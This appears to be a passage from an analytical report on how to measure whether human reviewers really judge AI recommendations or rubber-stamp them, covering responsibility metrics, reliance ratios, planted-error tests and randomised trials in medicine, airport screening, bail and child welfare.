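Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless "noise" and lets a human operator decide whether to engage them. The operator and the machine observe different properties of each object, and both can be mistaken. The model expresses each one's ability to tell targets from noise as d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average readings for the two kinds of object, measured in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, an observer with a d′ of 1 classifies 69% of objects correctly, and an observer with a d′ of 2.3 classifies 87% correctly.

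The operator in the model is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and has the same priorities as its designers. She needs less evidence of her own to engage when the machine indicates a target, and more when it indicates noise. The better the machine is, the more she adjusts, and the less often her own observation changes the result. If the machine's d′ is more than twice hers, her responsibility score falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times hers, the score is close to zero. If the machine's d′ is less than a third of hers, she is almost fully responsible.

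The operator has the final say on every object throughout, so her formal authority does not affect these figures. The score is also the same whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it. As Baum and Laux argued, these are different roles, but the same information passes between the operator and the machine in both.

The results change if the operator's priorities differ from the designers', for example if she considers hitting a civilian much worse than they did. In the model, an operator whose machine is three times as good as she is scores less than 10% if she and the machine use similar thresholds, but 40–50% if their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. The extra influence comes from her own view of what matters, which is closer to judgment than random overrides are, but Resp(Z) would count both the same way.

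### Computed, measured and felt responsibility

Real people may not behave like the rational operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested this by comparing the score the model computes for a rational operator with the score based on people's actual choices and with how responsible they felt.

Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it was an intact item, which tended to be shorter, or a defective one, which tended to be longer. A red or green square showed a computer's classification. Each student worked with a weak system (d′ of 1) and an accurate one (d′ of 2.3), completing 50 practice trials and 50 scored trials with each. The rectangles were easy to tell apart for half of the students and difficult for the other half.

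In three of the four combinations, the measured scores were fairly close to the computed ones (77% against 69%, 85% against 87% and 60% against 47%). But students with the difficult rectangles and the accurate system scored 46%, when an ideal person in their position would have scored 12%. In a second experiment with 30 students, the same combination gave 43%.

According to Douer and Meyer, these students overestimated their own ability. With the accurate system, they achieved a d′ of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better by copying it. Their additional "responsibility" came largely from overruling good advice. They may well have been exercising judgment, since they looked at the rectangles and responded to their length, but an employer who treated a high responsibility score as a sign of good oversight would have rewarded them for making the results worse.

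The second experiment also included a system that flagged items as defective much more readily. It flagged almost all of the defective items and 65% of the intact ones. As the model predicts, the students relied on this system much less, and they scored 85%, compared with a computed 73%.

The students reported how responsible they felt in a questionnaire. Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the average computed and measured scores correlated at 0.98, and the average measured and felt scores at 0.94. These correlations come from six group averages, so they don't show that an individual can accurately report her own contribution. A correlation can also be high when the levels are far apart, as 12% and 46% are. How responsible the students felt depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. If an investigator asks an officer how much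 of a decision was her own, her answer may mostly reflect her opinion of the software.

Managers may judge an operator's contribution differently from the operator. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a cheese factory where an alert tells the operator that a milk container is empty and needs flushing with detergent. The alerts are correct 99.975% of the time. Operators thought that, without the alert, they could correctly tell whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator believes that a container still has milk in it, the alert is right more than 99% of the time. Checking an empty container costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing one that still holds milk costs 5,040 on average. The cheapest policy is therefore to obey every alert, which gives the operator a responsibility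 score of 0.

Douer and colleagues asked five people at the factory about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The operator they interviewed thought the worker in the case had mostly acted correctly and bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held him fully responsible. The researchers see this as a sign that managers may unfairly blame people who rightly trusted a machine, though they call the interviews anecdotal.

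The managers' judgment may still have been reasonable. In the story, the shift manager had filled the container only half an hour earlier, and a full container normally lasts about four hours. An alert so soon after filling is much more likely to be false than the average alert, and the managers said the operator should have consulted the shift manager. The score of 0 describes a policy of obeying all alerts, but the managers were judging one decision, where there was a particular reason to doubt the alert.

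### Scoring a single decision

Resp(Z) can't be calculated for a single claim, because entropy is calculated from probabilities, which can't be estimated from one event. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, kept the formula for series of past decisions and added two measures for individual ones.

The first measure is the human's share of the information. It compares three estimates of how likely it is that, say, an alarm is genuine: one based only on the machine (S), one based only on what the person observed (H) and one that combines both in the best possible way (C). If D is the distance between two estimates, the human share is

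D(C, S) / (D(C, S) + D(C, H))

The measure uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the worked example, a system raises an alarm but the person sees strong evidence that nothing is wrong. The alarm is 72% likely to be genuine given only the machine's information, 1% given only the person's, and 8% given both. The combined estimate is much closer to the person's, so the human share is 79%.

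The other measure is how reasonable the person's action was, given everything she knew. It divides *e* to the power of the chosen action's expected value by the same expression for the best action, so the best action always scores 1. The person in the example rejected an alarm that turned out to be genuine, but her action still scores 1 because rejecting the alarm had by far the higher expected value. This seems right, since a sensible decision can turn out badly.

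An investigator would need a lot of information that the log lacks, including what the person observed, how often the machine errs and how good or bad each outcome would be. The first measure also assumes that the person combined the information perfectly. If an officer had a revealing payslip on her screen but was busy with a phone call, and the investigator assumed that she had taken it in, the calculation would overstate her contribution. The second measure rates only the action, not the process behind it, so an officer who approved a well-supported refusal without reading it could still score 1.

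The reasonableness score also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. In another of their examples, the second-best action scores nearly 80%. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten would leave the decision unchanged but reduce that score to about 9%.

### Weight of advice

When people estimate a number, researchers can measure how far they move towards the machine's answer. The *weight of advice* is

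(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an officer estimates a self-employed claimant's income at £900 a month. The software then recommends £1,300, and she settles on £1,000. She has moved £100 across a £400 gap, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had kept her estimate and 1 if she had adopted the software's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this measure suits numerical estimates, unlike measures that only record whether someone switched answers.

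The log would need to include the estimate she made before seeing the advice. Even then, the ratio is undefined if she and the software agree from the start, and erratic if they nearly agree. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of people making forecasts, excluded small gaps and cut off ratios below 0 or above 1. The average weights were 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A pooled estimate, in which large gaps count for more, gave 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for the personal one. This reverses the order of the two AIs, but the uncertainty ranges overlap too much to establish either order.

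A weight of 0.25 doesn't show why the officer moved. She may have found an invoice she had overlooked, or she may always move a quarter of the way to avoid an argument with her manager. If she moved the whole way, she may have rechecked carefully or simply given up.

### Measures that need the correct answer

If an office knows the correct answers, it can count how many errors each officer prevents or adds. Officer A's decisions contain 16 fewer errors than the software would have made alone, and Officer B's contain 20 more. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) generalizes this by defining the value of information as how much it could reduce the expected loss if someone used it optimally. An office that thinks a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful payment can assign the refusal a larger loss, whereas entropy does not account for which error is worse.

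In a field experiment on child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) compared the decisions workers made with an algorithm's help to those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm would have selected the same number of cases, starting with the highest predicted risk. Human oversight reduced disparities in investigations by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status. This is good evidence that the workers as a group contributed something valuable, but it doesn't show which decisions any of them judged.

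Other researchers study "appropriate reliance", which means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Many of the experiments also reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but these rates don't show whether agreeing or switching was correct. An older approach counts people as over-reliant whenever they end up with the AI's wrong answer, even if they had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer.

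Ten of the 22 experiments used a pair of ratios that avoid this problem:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which she changed to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which she kept her answer.

Suppose an officer called Priya records her own decision on each claim before she sees the software's. Like Nadia, she gets 95% right on her own, and she and the software disagree 68 times. She is wrong in 49 of those cases and switches to the software's decision in 42 of the 49, so her relative AI reliance is 86%. The software is wrong in the other 19, and she keeps her own decision in 15, so her relative self-reliance is 79%. Her final decisions include 12 errors, compared with 20 for the software alone and 50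 for Priya alone.

If she switched arbitrarily in 70% of disagreements, the two ratios would be about 70% and 30%. Arbitrary switching makes them add up to about 100%, whatever the rate. Priya's add up to 165%, so something that distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones must be affecting her decisions. This pair of measures comes closest to the philosophical standard because it compares what she does when there is a good reason to reject the recommendation with what she does when there isn't. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a similar distinction between how often people follow an AI and how well they tell its good advice from its bad.

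To calculate the ratios in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), the log would need to include both the correct answers and Priya's first decisions. The ratios also leave out the 932 claims on which she and the software agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that such cases don't show whether a person relied on the AI, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) leaves them out of its measures of appropriate reliance for the same reason.

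These experiments may also reveal little about ordinary work. Twenty of the 22 asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's, so they show only how people perform when they have to judge for themselves. Twenty of the 22 also used novices. The decision-theoretic framework likewise assumes that people have their own prediction, but an investigator can't assume this about someone suspected of rubber-stamping.

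### Degrees of responsibility

Computer scientists have also tried to measure how much one person's action mattered to an outcome that several people helped cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's action. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so N is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that this measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

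In the benefits office, no refusal takes effect without the officer's approval, so her click is decisive and she has a degree of 1 for every refusal she approves, whether or not she read the file. An investigator can calculate this from just the log and the office's rules. The degrees aren't shares of a total, so the software's recommendation can also have a degree of 1, if she would have granted the claim had the software recommended granting it. The investigator can't establish that from the log alone, because it depends on how she responds to recommendations.

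Douer and Meyer object that this measure describes one known set of actions, while a designer needs an average over many uncertain future ones. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises it for ignoring how many decisive groups a person belongs to. Suppose that overturning a refusal takes a manager and either of two officers, and that all three let it stand. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though nobody could have overturned the refusal without the manager. The paper prefers a measure based on the Shapley value, which in this case is the probability that a person would complete a decisive group if the three joined in a random order, giving the manager 2/3 and each officer 1/6.

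Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definitions, but they account for knowledge. Their *degree of blame* is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what she thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies a related approach to human-in-the-loop systems and compares what a person did with the alternatives.

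If an officer approves a refusal without reading it, knowing that 2% of the software's refusals are wrong, her degree of blame for wrongly refusing that claimant is 0.02. But Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may judge a doctor who prescribed a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure by what the doctor should have known. By that standard, if the payslip in the file plainly showed that the claimant qualified, and checking it was part of the officer's job, her degree of blame is close to 1, even though she never judged the case herself.

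## Testing reviewers with recommendations known to be wrong

An office can test whether an officer would reject a wrong recommendation by giving her one. It doesn't have to wait for the software to make a mistake, and it knows the correct answer because it chose the error. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and an ordinary log can't replace it. Most of these experiments have tested doctors. In some, even very experienced specialists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. In others, reviewers corrected errors that nobody had warned them about.

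### The same case with opposite recommendations

Suppose the office sends the same claim to 40 officers, with a recommendation to grant it on 20 of their screens and to refuse it on the other 20. If both groups grant the claim equally often, the recommendation had no overall effect. If every officer follows the recommendation, the contents of the file didn't affect the decisions. Experimenters usually compare separate groups because an officer who saw both versions would probably remember the first.

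*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this kind, run in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5% for the other group.

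The errors affected only half of the cases, so the harm in those cases was probably about twice the average. But a group that copied every recommendation would have got all three altered diagnoses wrong and could not have scored above 50% on first choices, so these physicians must have rejected or ignored many of the wrong recommendations. Some may have avoided the errors by not consulting ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it.

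The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment with much worse results, in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

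Some of these radiologists may have studied the image closely and still deferred for a good reason, because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. A test reveals more if the file alone shows that the recommendation is wrong, for example when it contains a payslip and the software has misread the income on it.

### Planted cases

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted cases since at least the early 2000s. Software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1% and 4% of the X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately reveals whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who detect too few of these items.

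A benefits office could do something similar with old claims whose correct outcomes it knows from later investigations. It would reverse the recommendation, change the claimant's name and put the claim in an officer's queue. The software would have to stop the officer's decision from taking effect, or approving the wrong recommendation might cut off a real person's benefits.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether airport screeners who catch more fictional threats also catch more real ones. They used four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million fictional threats and 728 screeners, and 1,184 covert tests in which the airport had sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who detected more fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation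 in the score on fictional threats went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

But screeners found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the planted ones, so the planted scores overstated their performance. Buser and colleagues point out that a screener who scores 90% on planted items probably won't detect 90% of actual threats. Planted cases seem to be better for identifying the more careful reviewers than for estimating how many real errors each would catch.

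One reason may be that screeners can recognise some of the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% looked artificial in some specific way or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. Planted benefits claims could also be recognisable, for example if they used an old version of the application form. An officer who learned to look for that form would score very well without checking anyone's income.

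Another weakness of the airport's score is that it counts only detections. An officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error, so the office also needs to know how she responds to correct recommendations. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, including many whose most serious problem was too much liquid. A benefits office could measure this rate by also planting some old claims with their correct recommendations unchanged.

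### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose an officer misses a share *m* of the errors in her files, and that she catches or misses each one independently. The chance that she catches *n* planted errors in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If her miss rate were 10%, she would catch 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time. A perfect score on 29 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that her miss rate is below 10%. For other rates, the office needs the smallest whole number that satisfies

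n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

A single miss raises the number considerably:

| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed if she catches all of them | Errors needed if she misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

The office has to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding more after each miss until the officer reached a passing total would lower the confidence level below 95%.

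Even a good reviewer is unlikely to get a perfect score on a long test. An officer who misses only 5% of errors would catch 29 in a row less than a quarter of the time. Officer A, who caught 18 of the 20 errors in her month, would do so about once in 20 attempts if 90% is her real rate. Failing to get a perfect score is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping. But a few cases are enough to identify someone who reads nothing, because an officer who normally catches half of the errors would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time.

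If the office planted ten cases a month, it would need three months to reach 29, six months to reach 59 and two and a half years to reach 299. By then the officer might be working quite differently. The office could plant 100 a month, but she would then see 120 errors a month instead of 20, and might become more suspicious than she is in ordinary work.

These numbers also apply only to the kinds of errors in the test. If all 29 planted errors are misplaced decimal points, an officer who catches every one may still overlook a forged tenancy agreement or a rule that changed last month. To rule out a 10% miss rate for each of five kinds of error, the office would need at least 145 cases. Some errors can't be planted because people disagree about the right answer. For example, an office can't test whether officers catch wrong judgments about "reasonable efforts" to find work until it has decided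 which judgments are wrong.

When the aim is to compare officers rather than to rule out a particular miss rate, the relevant measure is *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. Buser and colleagues found that reaching a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required 93 planted items per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. More were needed later because most screeners were doing well by then and their scores had become similar. It is unclear whether they had become better at finding threats or had just seen the same images too often.

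Before a score has consequences for someone, experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, gives the reliability of a test that is *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many cases. Reaching 0.9 in the last half-year would have taken 728 cases per screener, and no screener at the airport had seen that many. A manager who disciplined a benefits officer for missing two planted claims out of ten would be relying on far weaker evidence.

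### A first judgment before the recommendation appears

An office that doesn't want to make up wrong recommendations can use the software's real mistakes. It asks each officer for her decision before showing her the recommendation, then lets her revise it. Once the office learns the correct answers, it can check whether she changed a correct decision to match a wrong recommendation.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this method to test 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. After each answer, the physician saw the AI's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the AI's help.

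In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. The physician switched to the AI's answer in 110 of these (64%). In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician resisted the wrong advice in 31 (65%). These are the same two ratios calculated for Priya in the last section. They add up to 129%, while arbitrary switching would give about 100%, so the physicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

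The citations had a large effect on whether physicians rejected wrong advice from the AI. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported a wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one source supported it, they gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%). They accepted correct advice with apparent support not much more often, 77% of the time. With apparent support, the rates of accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice (35%) add up to only 112%, and they would add up to 100% if physicians accepted correct and wrong advice equally often.

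These physicians looked at the sources and responded to what they thought the sources showed, which is a relevant reason for a decision, so they were not rubber-stamping. But this made them poor safeguards against a wrong answer that seemed to have good evidence behind it. The comparison doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds, because physicians already inclined to agree with the AI may have been quicker to see support for it.

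The choice of denominator can make such results look better or worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. They switched from a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so nobody could have made that mistake. The same calculation for the dermatologists gives 17 out of 736, or about 2%, even though wrong advice changed their minds in 35% of the cases where it could have.

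If the office asked for a first judgment on every claim, and not just in a test, it would have evidence about each claim, because an officer who enters "refuse" before seeing the recommendation can't have copied it. But judging all 1,000 claims from scratch would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

### Hiding the recommendation at random

By showing the recommendation in a random half of cases and hiding it in the rest, an office can measure how much it changes decisions without showing anybody a false recommendation. Because the split is random, the two groups of cases are comparable on average. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses Dᵢ(1) for the decision that a person would make in case *i* with the recommendation and Dᵢ(0) for the decision without it.

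A study of 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared a judge's decisions with and without access to a recommendation based on the PSA, a pretrial risk assessment. The recommendation was either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. The judge's decisions agreed with it 69.9% of the time when the judge couldn't see it and 75.5% of the time when the judge could. An agreement rate of 70% can therefore arise without any influence from the recommendation, because the judge and the formula use some of the same facts.

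If the judge had rubber-stamped the recommendations, agreement would have risen from 70% to 100%. It rose by only 5.6 points, which suggests that something other than the recommendation determined most of the bail decisions. This is good evidence that the judge decided independently, but not that the judge decided well. Showing the recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, although the judge was more accurate than the recommendations alone would have been. *Man and machine* similarly concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

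A small average effect can also hide larger effects in opposite directions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of this trial, found little effect overall, but it found tentative signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and harsher towards men it classified as risky.

This design is less useful when the reviewer and the software usually agree anyway. Priya would agree with the software on 93% of claims without seeing its recommendations. If she saw them and rubber-stamped them, her agreement would rise by only seven points, to 100%. The office would have to find out who was right on the claims where she and the software differ.

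Hiding advice from reviewers in randomly chosen cases can also show that the advice improves decisions without replacing their judgment. In the child-protection experiment *Better Together?*, which had a sample of 4,681, teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could consult a risk score from 1 to 20 for a random set of families, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among the children in those families.

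The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score drew their attention to information it didn't include, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. An agreement rate would have reflected almost none of this contribution.

A test of this kind can also compare what reviewers write. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had a medical chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This makes wholesale copying of distinctive text unlikely. The researchers consider it compelling evidence that physicians were not adopting the chatbot's output directly, but if the chatbot mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway, the notes would look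 alike whether or not anyone had checked its suggestions.

### Reviewers who caught the errors

A software fault created an accidental experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk. For the riskiest cases, the tool displayed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores the tool displayed with the ones it should have displayed.

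The workers sent investigators in 66% of all cases with the "mandatory" label, but in only 57% of those where the label was a mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate nearly 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. Of the families they visited, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose scores should have been higher and 15% of the others, so the workers were apparently finding real problems.

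This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real work, because the workers weren't being tested. It is limited because "wrong" here means different from the score the tool should have produced, and that score might itself have been wrong about the child. The workers also still investigated most of the cases with a mistaken label, though some may have warranted investigation for reasons the tool didn't measure.

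De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several explanations. The workers could see the original records, including facts that the tool had misread. They had made these decisions for years without a score. The tool also didn't explain its scores, and an explanation might have tempted workers to read it instead of the records. The researchers couldn't vary any of these conditions, so they don't know which ones mattered. A benefits office should probably worry most about experience, since officers who join after the software arrives will never have worked without it.

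Experience also seems to have helped in a hospital study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. One of its 50 AI-written drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this from their notes, and the least experienced one left it in. A single invented treatment is a very small test, but it was easy to fail because the draft would have seemed fine to anyone who didn't compare it with the patient's actual treatment.

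Experience protected the radiologists much less, possibly because checking a mammogram rating is harder than remembering whether a patient had a splint. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

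Warnings may work better than explanations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 physicians trained in AI with six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The design partly resembled that of the trial in Pakistan, except that both groups saw the errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other.

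The improvement is useful for patients, but it doesn't establish that the physicians used their own judgment. The red light may have prompted them to re-examine the case, or they may have rejected whatever had a red light, as officer C did with recommendations labeled "low confidence". The researchers could find out by putting a green light on some wrong recommendations. Physicians who examined the cases themselves would still reject some of them.

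Working conditions also affect how well reviewers perform. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes an airport study in which detection of planted items began to fall after ten minutes when screeners were busy. The initial drop was only 2%, but the decline then accelerated. To prevent this, the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that researchers know little about how performance changes over that time. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up correct judgments about equally often with and without time pressure, but their estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry.

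The order in which people see the advice may matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some clinicians got the AI's opinion first and others got it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources. Asking for the human's opinion first still helps an investigator, because it leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer.

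### How tests and time change the reviewer

People tend to overlook things that rarely occur. Airports plant threats partly for this reason, since screeners who see a fictional gun every day are more likely to notice a real one. Planted errors might likewise make officers in a benefits office more careful. That would be good for claimants, but the results would show how officers perform when they know that tests are under way, and they might be less careful once the tests ended.

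Tests can also do harm. At airports, a screener may wrongly assume that a bag is safe after seeing a message that it contains no fictional item. Officers may resent managers who try to trick them. And if planted errors make the software look worse than it is, officers may start to override good recommendations.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models how the design of an experiment can affect the people in it. In one model, a judge pays more attention to an algorithm the more often its advice appears. In another, she trusts it less as she sees more errors. In a third, she has limited capacity and responds less as the number of "high risk" warnings rises. The models are theoretical, but they give a reason to doubt that the Wisconsin judge, who saw the assessment in only about half of the cases, would have treated it the same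 way if it had appeared in all of them. They also suggest that the mammogram results, where 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, may not apply to software that is wrong 2% of the time.

Reviewers also change as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for this. They separate four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose officers make 50 errors per 1,000 claims before using the software, 12 when they first get it, and 20 after a year, when they have stopped reading the files. If the office then removes the software, they make 80 because they are out of practice.

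- The *immediate effect* is the change when officers first get the software, from 50 errors to 12.
- The *habituation effect* is the change as they get used to it, from 12 errors to 20.
- The *global effect* compares a year with the software to a year without it, 20 errors against 50. It is the sum of the other two.
- The *skilling effect* compares officers who have just lost the software with officers who never had it, 80 errors against 50.

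An office that looked only at the global effect would see 30 fewer errors but wouldn't notice that its officers had stopped deciding claims during the year. A one-week trial wouldn't reveal this either, because the officers would still be reading then. Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some people to use the algorithm throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at staggered dates, so that researchers can estimate all four effects.

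### Checklists and experiments

Regulators may settle for a simpler check because testing takes work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking that human oversight is effective, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has been trained, knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and has a button to stop the system. An auditor using empirical tests would watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

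Checklists take little effort and can find some problems without an experiment, such as a "reject" button that doesn't work. But Tom and Ruth could satisfy every item without opening a file. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of relevant training, which would surely satisfy a checklist, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points.

Experiments need people who can design them and interpret the results. Findings from a hospital may not apply to a benefits office, and an office may have to repeat its tests whenever the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues also point out that some requirements have no agreed standard of success. For example, no decision process can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so people may disagree about whether an overseer was right to reject a recommendation as unfair.

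They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by testing empirically when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. An office full of rubber-stampers might pass without raising any doubts, and nobody would then test it. Testing a random sample of offices, including those with perfect checklists, would be safer. A few planted cases per officer would be enough to find the worst officers, because someone who reads nothing will miss nearly all the planted cases.

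### From a disposition to one decision

Suppose a claimant appeals against a refusal that officer A approved in March, and the office defends it by citing her test results. An audit shows that the refusal was correct, but the claimant wants to know whether a person really decided it. A has rejected 90% of wrong recommendations and approved 99.8% of right ones.

Nobody can observe what she would have done if this refusal had been wrong, but the two rates limit how often she would have approved such a refusal anyway. Suppose she would approve the recommendations on 99.8% of a set of claims if they were correct, and reject them on 90% of the same claims if they were wrong. Then she would do both on at least 89.8% and at most 90% of the claims. So she would have rejected about 90% of the correct recommendations she approved, had they been wrong.

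This is a strong result for her approvals as a whole, if the test claims resemble the real ones and she worked the same way on both. The 90% comes from only 20 errors, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

The figure is harder to apply to the claimant's case. If the investigator knows only that A approved the refusal, 90% may be a fair estimate of the chance that she would have caught an error in it. If the log shows that she never opened the payslips, the relevant figure is the share of errors she catches in claims whose payslips she doesn't open, which may be zero. Matching tests to the case on more details, such as the time of day, makes the comparison closer but leaves fewer tests to use, and no test matches the case exactly.

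Even a direct test doesn't always show whether reviewer A decided the claim in front of her. If she misses a planted error, she may have read the file properly and overlooked a figure. If she catches one, she almost certainly judged that claim, but the claimant was invented and the decision had no effect.

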